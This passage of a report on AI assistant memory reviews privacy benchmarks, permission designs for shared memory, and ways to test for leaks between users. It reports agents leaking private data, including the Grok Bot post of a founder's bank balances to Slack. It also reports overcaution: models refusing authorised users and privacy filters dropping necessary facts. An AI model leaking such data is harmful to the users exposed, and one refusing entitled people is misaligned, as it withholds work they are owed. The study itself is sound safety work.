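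The examples are difficult by design. A search program kept changing the memories and questions to find combinations that made three models fail. The researchers then tried the best ones on other models and checked every example by hand. Each model answered each leakage question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. The median failure rate for leakage across 18 models, 53%, is therefore not an estimate of how often assistants do this in ordinary chats. It is more useful for comparing models, as in this selection:

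| Model | Cross-domain leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91% | 12% |

The worst combination was memories about education in answers about health, with a failure rate of 61%. Another common failure was applying the user's attributes to someone in a similar situation, much as an assistant might rule out penicillin for Ana's son because of her allergy. Stored beliefs caused failures even more often, at a median rate of 97.8%.

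CIMemories and PersistBench count different things as errors. CIMemories follows contextual integrity, so an error is revealing a fact to a recipient who should not learn it. PersistBench has no outside recipient, and an error is letting an irrelevant memory distort the answer. The Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's dog picture would count as an error in PersistBench, although only he saw it. Now suppose Ana's loan application explains that she missed payments because of depression. A test of relevance might pass this, since it is relevant to the loan, but she may not want the bank to know. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

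### What newer models do

The newest models tested in PersistBench, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and current ones may do better. But *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models routinely leak sensitive details from memories and connected tools into the messages they write, even when developers have added safeguards.

Tamber and colleagues also had 599 people judge messages written by AI agents. When two people judged the same message, they agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information. So even a perfectly careful assistant would sometimes share information that one person considers private, or withhold information that another person would be happy to share.

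Other recent tests found many leaks. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) simulated office tasks in which agents had to pass on essential information and withhold sensitive details, and found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested commercial assistants in June and July 2026 using invented people. Gemini had a leakage rate of 31.9% when it could send email to someone else. This demonstration seems to have relied on specially crafted content, so it shows that a deployed assistant can leak memories by email but not how often it does so in normal use.

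### Bank balances in a work channel

In October 2026, the technology founder and investor Shane Mac wrote that Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had posted his bank balances in his company's Slack under his own name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post, a "monthly financial audit", also itemised his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym. When Mac complained, the bot apologised and said it would delete the post.

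Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. The explanations are compatible. The shared computer could have given an agent that could post to Slack access to Mac's financial data, and that agent could then have confused two chats and posted to the wrong one.

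Mac had connected his bank account, so the balances may never have been saved as a memory. The error would be the same either way, because the agent had the right person's data but sent it to the wrong audience.

The Cursor documentation page *Work with Grok Bot* advises people to create a separate bot when work has its own goal, tools or rules about what needs approval. Each bot has its own conversation and working context, but the bots share a computer. Someone could reasonably assume that giving one bot their expenses and another their office messages would keep the two apart.

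### When a personal account becomes a work account

People can also combine home and work memories deliberately, without expecting all the consequences. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, when someone joins an employer's ChatGPT Business workspace and chooses to merge their personal workspace into it, all their conversations and memories move to the employer's workspace, where ChatGPT continues to use them. The merge cannot be undone, and the personal workspace is permanently deleted.

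Ana's colleagues could not open her memories, because each person's memories stay tied to their own account. But the assistant that helps her write to her manager would now have access to everything she had told it at home.

The merger also ties Ana's personal memories to her employer's decisions. She could lose access to them if the company missed a payment, though she would regain it if the company reactivated the workspace. If the company permanently deleted the workspace, it would delete her memories too, and nobody could recover them. The workspace's owner can also switch off memory for everyone.

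OpenAI does not explain in the FAQ what happens to merged memories when an employee leaves. Ana would not have her old personal workspace to return to, so before merging she should ask who will control the memories and whether she can take them with her. If she declines to merge, her personal conversations and memories stay private and separate from the workspace.

### What each safeguard forgets

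Memory limited to a project lets an assistant remember a subject without carrying it into unrelated chats. Willison asked for this after finding his location in the dog picture, and OpenAI released "Project-only memory" in August 2025. Ana could keep her job search in one project and her health in another. But if she planned a trip in a third and asked what medicines to pack, the assistant would not know about her allergy.

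There is little direct evidence on how much useful context such boundaries lose. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined whether grouping memories by domain changes how models handle privacy. Pulipaka and colleagues did test filters that limit which memories reach the model:

| Memories the model received | Cross-domain leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
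|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 19–20% |
| Those another model selected | 31% | 27% |
| Those with at least 60% similarity to the question | 0% | 97% |

The strictest filter stopped the leakage by removing nearly everything useful. A project boundary might work better because a person chooses it and it doesn't depend on similar wording. But it would not stop the leaks that Mireshghallah and colleagues found within a single area. A project about money could contain both the income that a loan officer needs to know and a family loan that shouldn't be shared with the bank.

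An unpersonalised temporary chat loses the most context because it doesn't use memories. It suits a single letter for which Ana can easily supply the facts, but she has to know in advance that her memories might cause trouble. In 2025, Willison found a less drastic option: archiving an unusual conversation so that it would not influence later ones. This removes one subject and leaves the rest of the memory available.

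Separate work and personal profiles need less day-to-day attention, but they still create false non-matches. For example, the work assistant won't have a record that Ana is vegetarian when it books a team dinner. Telling it once is a small inconvenience for keeping her therapy out of her work email. Files and connected accounts must also be separate, or information from one profile may reach the other through them.

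Telling a model to be discreet also makes it leave out useful information. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 several instructions, the strictest of which was to use the minimum set of facts and put privacy above everything else. The more cautious instructions reduced violations but also completeness. PersistBench found the same with an instruction to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary. A prompt refined by trial and error achieved a better balance. Its instructions were to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

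Having a model reason before it answers may help, but the evidence is mixed. In CIMemories, reasoning reduced one Qwen-3 model's violations with almost no loss of completeness. In PersistBench, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 leaked less than the non-reasoning version (49.5% versus 61.5%), but the reasoning version of a larger Qwen3 model leaked more (91% versus 76%).

Training for discretion looks more promising. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, describes a method that taught models what to disclose using only 700 invented examples. It substantially reduced improper disclosure while preserving task performance, and the improvement carried over to a separate privacy test. Later training could undo such gains, though. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that models fine-tuned to be helpful may start volunteering private memories, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute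 in a visa application.

A filter can also check a message just before it is sent. When Claude uses someone's personal connectors, such as their email or calendar, for a task in a Slack channel, it screens the result before posting it. Anthropic says Claude looks for health information, pay, passwords and unannounced plans, among other things. The company calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee" and recommends an option that shows the user every result before it is posted.

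This kind of filter doesn't delete any memories, so the assistant can still use all of Ana's to work out an answer. But a recruiter's ordinary messages are about candidates, another category on Anthropic's list, so the filter might keep stopping messages that are proper. People who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them without reading them.

### The case for one assistant that knows everything

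Many people would find these boundaries annoying. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes connecting Grok Bot to his X account for a daily news brief and to his work account to watch for support requests. He was delighted that each connection took only a login. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* notes that agents can become more capable as people give them more access.

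The objection is reasonable, because much of the value of memory comes from connections that nobody planned. An assistant that remembers both Ana's allergy and her trip can give better advice than two assistants that each remember only one. But it doesn't have to share everything it remembers with other people. In PersistBench, a model could use helpful memories well without being bad at ignoring irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 missed a helpful memory in only 2% of examples and had one of the lower leakage rates.

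The same assistant could therefore apply different standards for different readers. If telling Ana's manager about her therapy would be 50 times as bad as leaving out something he needed to know, Tepping's rule again sets the threshold at about 98%, here for the probability that the fact belongs in the email. In a private chat, mentioning an irrelevant memory might be no worse than missing a useful one, which would lower the threshold to 50%. The assistant could then use its whole memory when talking to Ana and ask her before putting a doubtful fact into something another person will read.

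Asking works less well for agents that run unattended. McAteer's support bot checks for new requests every fifteen minutes, and it would be of little use to him if he had to approve every step. Such a bot should have access only to what its job requires, even if its owner also has a private assistant with access to everything.

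## Memory that a team shares on purpose

Keeping each user's memory separate also prevents assistants from sharing useful knowledge. If Ana's assistant has worked out how to file expenses on her company's confusing website, her colleague Ben's assistant will have to work it out again.

### What a team gains

Hu and colleagues measured this benefit in September 2026, in the same study where they found agents copying other users' habits. They built a memory system called ShareMem, which shares methods but keeps preferences private. For example, a shared entry about ordering food might include the step of checking the user's diet before choosing a dish. The agent then looks up the diet in the current user's memory.

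With all four models tested, ShareMem did better than agents that could learn only from their own user's past tasks. Depending on the model, it raised the proportion of correct steps in a web navigation test by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, the success rate on tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and scores on a coding test by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100.

These gains are modest, and the web test favoured sharing. Its main version gave the examples for each website to one user and the test tasks to another, so no user had experience of the site they were tested on. When users' own memories covered the right site for about half of the tasks, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3, and when they covered it for nearly all tasks, it disappeared. Pooled memory may therefore help a new employee much more than someone who has done the job for years.

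Shared memory also spreads bad methods. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with recordings of agents' own attempts, agents with shared memory lost 5.9 points, while those without it lost 1.5.

In both the service and coding tests, every model had a lower average score when users shared preferences as well as methods. When the search ranked all preferences by similarity alone, fewer than two of the ten it returned belonged to the current user.

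### Why separate stores are not enough

A partition or an ownership filter would keep Ben's preferences away from Ana, but some facts don't belong to one person. A product's launch date matters to the whole team, whoever mentioned it first. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that systems with several agents usually go to one of two extremes. Either every agent can read everything, or each has its own memory and learns nothing from the others. The survey suggests basing access on roles, so that a project manager's agent could read summaries of a developer's work but not the code.

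Whether someone should see a memory may depend on their task and the date as well as their role. A payroll officer may need an employee's salary to pay her, but not to plan her leaving party. A contractor may have a right to a project's files only until Friday. *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that a memory's text can't show who may read it, where it came from, or whether someone has since withdrawn its source. The service has to store that information with the text and check it each time it uses the memory.

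*GateMem* (2026) tested how well assistants handle changing facts and permissions. Its 91 simulated histories take place in medical, office, education and household settings and involve an average of about 13 people each. In the medical ones, a relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the patient's test results. The benchmark uses 2,218 questions to check whether an assistant gives information to people who are entitled to it, withholds it from those who aren't, and stops using facts that someone has asked it to forget.

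The overall score multiplies the three success rates, so an assistant that managed 90% on each would score only 73%. No method did well on all three. Putting the whole history into the prompt often gave the best overall score but took a lot of computation. Methods that searched a memory took less but still leaked forbidden or deleted information.

### Private notes, shared notes and changing permissions

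Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a system designed for permissions that change. It works in four steps:

1. The system records which agents each person may use and which resources, such as databases, each agent may reach. These permissions can change at any time.
2. After an agent answers a question, one rule decides what to save in the user's private memory and another decides what to save in shared memory. Either rule can remove names, cut sensitive details or save nothing.
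3. Each note carries a permanent record of when the system created it, which user it came from, which agents contributed and which resources they used.
4. When someone asks a new question, the system compares these records with the current permissions and gives the agent only notes that pass. A further rule can limit or filter them.

Let u be the user, a the agent serving that user, t the current time and m a note. The note passes if:

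A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The first condition requires that the user may now use every agent that contributed to the note. The second requires that the serving agent may now reach every resource the note draws on. So when someone loses a permission, the old notes that depend on it become unavailable without anyone having to find and edit them.

The formula doesn't include the note's owner, so the system has to check separately that a private note belongs to the person asking. The formula also treats two people alike if they may use the same agents. If a payroll clerk and the head of HR share an agent, it can't reserve executives' salaries for the head of HR. The design allows extra rules for individual users, but somebody has to write them.

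In the first of three experiments, five users put questions to six specialist agents. When half of the questions overlapped, the agents used up to 61% fewer resources with shared memory than with separate memories. Average accuracy with shared memory stayed above 90%, slightly higher than with separate memories.

The second experiment used 200 business questions and gave four roles different permissions. Sharing reduced resource use again, but the questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy.

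In the third experiment, the researchers gradually granted permissions and then revoked them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. The permission checks worked, but searching the answers for facts from revoked sources would have been a stronger test. The researchers also warn that the language models in the system may occasionally break its policies.

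### When Ana changes jobs

Suppose Ana moves from HR to marketing at the end of May, and Ben takes over her old job. HR staff may use the planning agent, which can access the project calendar, and the pay agent, which can access both the calendar and the salary database. Marketing staff may use only the planning agent. The table shows who can get each shared note through at least one agent.

| Shared note | Written by | Sources | Ana in May | Ana in June | Ben in June |
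|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launch has moved to 14 September | planning agent | calendar | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineers' median salary is €62,000 | pay agent | salary database | yes | no | yes |
| Delay hiring, because the launch has slipped and the salary budget is spent | pay agent | calendar, salary database | yes | no | yes |

The rule handles the move well. Ben can read what HR learned before he arrived, and Ana loses access to the salary notes on the day her permissions change. If she had saved the median salary as a private note, the same rule would stop her from reading it in June, even though she owns the note and may still remember the figure.

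The third note is harder because it summarises two sources, and Ana is still allowed to see only one of them. The rule hides the whole summary, including the harmless news about the launch. She can get that news from the first note, unless the memory software deleted that note after writing the summary.

This problem grows as software combines more notes into one summary. Suppose an employee has a 90% chance of being allowed to see each source, independently of the others. She could read a summary of two sources 81% of the time (0.9²), but a summary of ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A team that kept condensing its memory could end up with summaries that hardly anyone is allowed to read.

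There are three obvious things to do with such a summary:

- Hiding it from Ana protects the salary data and leaves the summary available to Ben, but she loses the harmless part.
- Rewriting it from the sources she may still see would restore that part, at the cost of running a model again and keeping several versions.
- Deleting it would also take it away from Ben, who needs it.

Deletion makes more sense when the company withdraws a document from everyone. The software then has to find every summary based on the document, so *MAP-Graph* links each memory to its sources and to any earlier memories it came from. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can otherwise survive in material derived from it.

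Any of these solutions can fail if the list of sources is incomplete. In May, Ana might have typed the median salary into a chat with the planning agent. A note based on that chat would list only the planning agent and perhaps the calendar as sources, so everyone in marketing could read it in June. To prevent this, the write rule would have to recognise the salary as sensitive, which depends on a model's judgment. A cautious default would help. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* treats any memory with a missing or faulty sharing label as private, which would keep Ana's chat private unless somebody chose to share it.

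Teams can also share less. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces that save task settings and finished work but no conversations. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can ask questions or add their own data without changing the original. This keeps stray remarks out of the shared memory, but viewers can still ask about the underlying data, so permissions need to be updated when someone changes jobs.

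### Eight models and 265 team decisions

An agent that has permission to read a fact must still judge whether to pass it on. PiSAs, the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, tests this judgment in 265 invented scenarios from six fields, including healthcare, aviation and IT. In each scenario, one member of a team is responsible for a decision, such as who should take on a job or whether a patient can go home, and colleagues may hold some of the facts.

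Every fact has two labels, one for its relevance to the decision and one for who may see it. These can differ. For example, someone in HR may be allowed to know about an employee's medical appointment but need only its time to schedule a meeting. People do not always agree on who should see a fact, and human annotators matched the label for who may see it in 80.6% of cases.

The researchers tested three layouts:

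- In the single layout, one agent serves everyone and has all the facts.
- In the centralised layout, each person has an agent, and all messages between agents go through a coordinator.
- In the decentralised layout, each person has an agent, and the agents contact one another directly.

They gave eight models strict privacy instructions and no memory. The table shows the averages across the models.

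| Result | Single | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts shared | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Hidden facts that reached the wrong person's agent | 100% | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Necessary facts gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |
| Runs with any leak or missing fact | 100% | 91.0% | 90.7% |

The two figures of 100% are true by definition, because everyone in the single layout uses an agent that has all the facts. Failure rates in the other layouts ranged from 79.6%, for GPT-6 Astra in the decentralised layout, to 100%. They are so high partly because one leaked or missing fact fails a run, so an agent could handle most facts properly and still fail nearly every time.

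No scenario involves an attacker, and each has a correct solution that reveals nothing inappropriate, so the models could in principle have avoided the leaks without losing accuracy. But dividing the facts among several agents reduced leaks largely because the agents shared less information of any kind, and they then made more wrong decisions.

As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of the facts that had nothing to do with the task. But it shared 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A filter that removed only unrelated personal information would therefore miss most of these leaks.

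### How leaks move from messages into memory

Gupta and colleagues then gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the decentralised layout a private memory and access to a shared one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the necessary facts, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were. They also put fewer inappropriate facts in their messages. With the strictest instructions, the rate fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

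But the leaks had mostly moved into memory, and the share of hidden facts that the wrong person's agent could access rose to 36–50%.

A shared memory also spreads each mistake further. If an agent in a team of six sends a private fact in a message, the fact may reach only one other agent, but if it saves the fact in shared memory, all five others can read it. They can do so without asking, so the agent that saved it has no chance to refuse. Because the fact no longer appears in a message, someone who monitored only the messages would wrongly conclude that privacy had improved.

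The benchmark counts a violation as soon as a hidden fact enters a memory that the wrong person's agent can read, even if nobody ever asks about it. The 36–50% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of secrets that colleagues actually learned. On the other hand, the memory lasted for only one run, so the test could not show how leaks build up over months of work or what happens when someone's role changes. The detailed comparison also covers only one model.

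The researchers tried two filters on the agent's output in the single layout. Both reduced the share of inappropriate facts from about 25% to 6%, but the share of necessary facts that got through also fell, from 97% to 75% with one filter and 78% with the other.

A small model trained to respect privacy did worse than the general models, sharing 76% of the inappropriate facts. The researchers suspect that it was too small. An output filter also leaves the shared memory unchanged, so the next agent can still find a private fact that the filter removed from one answer.

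### Refusing the right person

A shared assistant can protect secrets by refusing almost everyone, including people who are entitled to an answer. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models both for leaking secrets and for refusing entitled users. In one test, a model controlled access to confidential information, such as a salary database that an HR director was allowed to use but an engineer was not. Some simulated users falsely claimed authority. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

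| Model | Protecting private information | Helping authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has an almost perfect score in the first column but often failed to help people who had permission. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to give up one for the other.

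Privacy also declined during longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made the model look much safer than it was.

In another test, the models had to schedule meetings for several people. GLM-5.3 had the highest overall success rate, 80.1%, with 85.2% when participants gave their full availability and 75.0% when they gave only part of it at first. Other models sometimes chose a time before everyone had replied. A shared memory of people's calendars would reduce this problem, but it could also reveal what their appointments were for.

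The users were simulated, and some were trying to get around the rules, so the scores don't predict error rates in an ordinary office. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the model. They advise against using seniority alone to decide whom an assistant should obey, and favour explicit records of who owns information, who has delegated authority and who has consented. Wang and colleagues also say shared memory needs people's consent, and that users should be able to inspect and delete what a system has learned from them.

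### Group chats and workplace assistants

ChatGPT's group chats avoided the problem because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), they neither used anyone's personal memory nor created new memories from the conversation. Adding someone to an existing chat made a copy of it for the group. If ChatGPT had mentioned Ana's allergy in the original chat, the copy would presumably have included it, even though the group chat did not use her memory.

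The strict rule annoyed some users. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT treated a group's creator like a stranger. The user proposed an option to load only the creator's memory, so that ChatGPT would not mix up different people. But this option could still have revealed the creator's private details to the rest of the group.

OpenAI has been winding down group chats since 9 July 2026. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains that nobody can create or join one, although existing members can still read their history and, outside the UK, may be able to send messages for now. Some plans still let people share a project. According to OpenAI, everyone in a shared project works from the same files, instructions and conversation history, so every member can read a private remark made in one of its chats.

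Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, keeps memory by channel instead of by person. Anthropic says that anyone in a channel can read and change that channel's notes, while one-to-one messages have separate notes. From a public channel, Claude can also save notes for the whole workspace, and it reads those notes in every channel, including private ones.

This arrangement makes some role changes simple. If HR has a private channel, Ana loses access to its notes when she leaves the channel, and Ben gains access when he joins. Claude's access to other software also depends largely on the channel, because administrators set up the service accounts it uses. Inviting someone to a channel may therefore let them reach that software through Claude, as well as read the channel's messages. Claude is disabled by default in channels that include a guest.

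A channel that changes from private to public is harder to handle. An earlier version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that new sessions would stop reading the notes Claude had saved while the channel was private. Under the current rules, the notes stay with the channel and Claude keeps using them, so people who join later could ask Claude about something the team discussed in private. Keeping the notes means the team doesn't have to teach Claude its conventions again, but someone should review the notes before making the channel public.

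When a public channel becomes private, the notes Claude saved from it for the whole workspace remain available everywhere until an owner deletes them. Removing Claude from a channel doesn't delete its memory either, and adding it back restores the notes. If administrators revoke a credential, sessions already running may keep it for a short time.

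## Testing for mix-ups before and after release

A developer who tests an assistant alone will miss most mix-ups, because there are no other users' memories to leak. A good test needs many users at once. It has to measure how often the assistant fails to remember what a user told it, as well as how often it leaks one user's memories to another, because an assistant that remembers nothing will never leak.

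### A marker for each user

The simplest method is to create synthetic users and give each one a unique fact. Researchers call this kind of planted text a canary. *CanaryBench* (2026) describes planting unique strings in conversations, summarising groups of those conversations, and counting a leak whenever a string appears word for word in a summary. The same method works for memory. If a synthetic user named Ana has a canary that appears in another user's prompt, the tester knows that Ana's data has leaked.

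*ContextLeak* (2025) gives examples of three kinds of marker: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", and a string of 16 rare word fragments. Random digits are easy to search for and won't appear by coincidence, but a model that writes short notes may leave them out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports tests of how well markers survive when software prepares web pages for an agent. Ordinary software kept almost all of them. When a language model extracted the text, each marker shown survived more than 60% of the time, though at 60% an exact-string search would still miss four leaks in ten.

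Each synthetic user should therefore have a random code inside a believable fact, such as a locker number, and an ordinary fact that changes the right answer to some question, such as an allergy. The code makes it easy to trace where the data went, while the allergy shows whether the assistant acts on it. The test then has four steps:

1. Each user tells the assistant their facts in normal conversation.
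2. All the users carry out ordinary tasks at the same time. Many ask about the same topics, so that their notes compete in the search.
3. The tester searches every prompt, reply, log and cache for other users' markers, and compares each account before and after. This separates exposure from misuse and from lasting changes.
4. Each user asks questions that depend on their own facts, and the tester counts how many the assistant gets right.

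The table shows what to plant for each of the five steps in the life of a memory.

| Step | What to plant | False match | False non-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the requester | Two people on one tablet, and one person with two accounts | Ben's question opens Ana's profile | Ana's question doesn't open her own profile |
| Writing the note | A mother's allergy, and two women named Sarah | The note gives the mother's allergy to Ana | One Sarah gets two separate entries |
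| Storing it | Notes from sessions that overlap in time | Ana's marker is under Ben's account number | Ana's marker is missing from her account |
| Retrieving it | Almost identical notes in different accounts | Ana's marker reaches Ben's prompt | Ana's marker doesn't reach her own prompt when she needs it |
| Using it | A fact that applies to Ana but not to her son | The assistant applies Ana's allergy to her son | The allergy is in Ana's prompt, but the assistant ignores it |

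Finding no marker means little unless the test could have detected one. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten benchmarks for agents' memory, counts a deletion as successful only if the agent knew the fact beforehand, because otherwise a system could get credit for forgetting something it had never learned.

Testers can also plant faults to check that a test catches them. Gupta and colleagues used two language models to look for mistakes in their benchmark's scenarios, and checked the models by adding 105 known errors to one set of materials. The models found 83% of the easy errors, 74% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones, with no false alarms on 15 controls. To check a memory test this way, testers can turn off the owner filter in a test copy of the service. If the search still finds none of the other users' markers, the test is probably broken.

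### Namesakes, shared tablets and deleted accounts

Random synthetic users are too easy to tell apart, so the test also needs people whom the software is likely to confuse. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek et al., 2024) examines errors in PatentsView, a public database that groups US patents by inventor. Shared names often caused false matches, even when other details pointed to two different people. False non-matches often came from abbreviated middle names, hyphens or reordered names. A memory test could therefore include two women named Ana Silva, and a third whose name appears sometimes as "Ana M. Silva" and sometimes as "Silva Ana".

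Results for hard cases should be reported separately because the overall average would hide them. *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) recommends leaving identical twins out of the false match rate because their scores follow a different distribution. Makers of household assistants should still include twins and other relatives in their tests.

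*AFA* (2026) describes a case that testers can use for shared devices, in which a grandmother asks about her medication and gets an answer shaped by her grandson's questions about games. The tester can have both of them use one tablet under the same login, then check whether her answers contain his markers and whether the assistant can still recall her medicines.

To test a role change, the tester can move a synthetic employee from HR to marketing mid-session. Her HR markers should stop appearing in her prompts, and her successor should be able to retrieve them.

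After deleting a user, the tester should keep looking for that user's markers in other people's prompts, in summaries and in storage. In MilaMem, a prototype that Goel and colleagues built, deleting a memory hides it from search but leaves it in a raw log. The tester can also give a deleted user's old phone number or email address to a new synthetic user, to check whether the service reconnects that number or address to the old profile.

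### What a clean result proves

Suppose a test runs n times without a leak. If every trial has the same probability p of leaking, independently of the others, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

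p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula for samples of more than 30 patients when a surgeon has not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, the surgeon can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

Arceo and Narsing found no leaks in 300 probes of a store with an ownership check, which puts the upper bound on the leak rate at 1%. At that rate, a million such requests could produce 10,000 leaks. The true rate is probably far lower, because a correctly written check should work every time, but the evidence for that comes from examining the code, not from the 300 probes.

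Showing that the leak rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a leak, or about three and a half days at ten trials per second. Measuring a rate that low takes longer. Mansfield and Wayman describe a rule that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At one leak per million, that means about 30 million trials. False non-matches, in which the assistant fails to recall a user's own fact, usually take far fewer trials to measure. If they happen 2% of the time, 1,500 trials will produce about 30 of them.

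These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials often aren't. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000. Similarly, asking one synthetic user the same question 1,000 times reveals little about other users.

Faults that depend on several requests running at once violate the assumption more seriously. The ChatGPT fault in March 2023 needed a cancelled request, and cancellations were rare until a server change made them common. Three million clean trials the day before that change would have been little help, because the change raised the probability of a leak. Leaks from such a fault also come in bursts, since one bad connection can affect several requests.

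In the extreme case, each test run is either healthy or faulty as a whole. Three million requests in 300 runs would then count as only 300 trials. Finding no leaks would show that fewer than about 1% of runs are faulty, which is a much weaker claim than fewer than about one leak per million requests.

A better test varies the conditions and can include cancelling requests halfway through, forcing retries, restarting servers and switching accounts on the same connection, all under heavy load. The team should repeat it after any change to the servers, even if the memory software hasn't changed.

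### Right pairs and wrong profiles

Testers also have to decide what to count. With pairwise measures, they check whether each pair of notes the software has assigned to the same person belongs together. With whole-profile measures, they check whether each person's complete set of notes is right.

Suppose 100 people have ten notes each. Each person's notes form 45 pairs, for a total of 4,500. The table compares two faults.

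| Fault | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | People whose profile is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each person's notes is in the next person's profile | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Ten people's profiles have merged into one | 50% | 100% | 90% |

With misplaced notes, each profile has nine of its owner's notes and one from another user, so 36 of its 45 pairs are correct. The pairwise scores look fair even though every profile contains someone else's note. With the merged profile, 100 notes form 4,950 pairs, nearly all of them wrong, so one bad merge halves the precision of the whole store. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) warns that pairwise measures can be too optimistic when people care only about the final result for each entity.

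Counting only perfect profiles is too harsh in another way, because a profile with one wrong note scores the same as one with 90. Binette, Baek and colleagues use two more informative counts, which for an assistant would be the number of other people's notes in a user's profile and the number of the user's own notes missing from it. A company could report how many users have each kind of error, along with the average counts.

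Any of these measures can look better than it should in a small test. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which the true pairwise precision was 52%. Estimates based only on links within a sample of people were always above 80% and usually close to 100%. Most false links connected someone in the sample to someone outside it, so these estimates missed them. A memory test should therefore count notes from anyone in the store, and the store should hold about as many profiles as the live service.

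To get a realistic estimate of PatentsView's accuracy, two staff members each checked the records of the same 100 inventors. They removed patents that belonged to other people and searched for missing ones. Their results gave a precision of 87% to 88% and a recall of 95% to 96%, whereas earlier benchmark tests had reported nearly perfect scores. Patents are public, but checking an assistant this way would mean reading users' stored memories, so the company would need their consent or synthetic users.

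### When a model checks the answers

A string search can find a locker code but not a paraphrased mention of an allergy, so testers often ask a language model to judge whether a text reveals a fact. Gupta and colleagues checked such judges for PiSAs, their benchmark of privacy in teams. Seven people made 781 judgments on questions about whether particular facts appeared in agents' text, and 768 of these questions had a majority answer. Two inexpensive models together agreed with the human majority 88.7% of the time. The rate was 85.0% for facts that agents had gathered before a decision and 91.4% for messages between agents.

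Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The judges' kappa was 0.775, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half of the cases. This level of agreement is good for comparing systems that leak often, but the estimate is less precise than 768 cases might suggest because the cases came from only 39 recorded runs.

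High agreement can also be meaningless. In another part of the same study, a fixed rule always marked certain facts as visible. People agreed with the rule in 83.6% of cases, but kappa was exactly 0 because the rule never gave any other answer. A leak detector could have the same problem. If one reply in a million leaks, a judge that always answers "no leak" will be right 99.9999% of the time but miss every leak.

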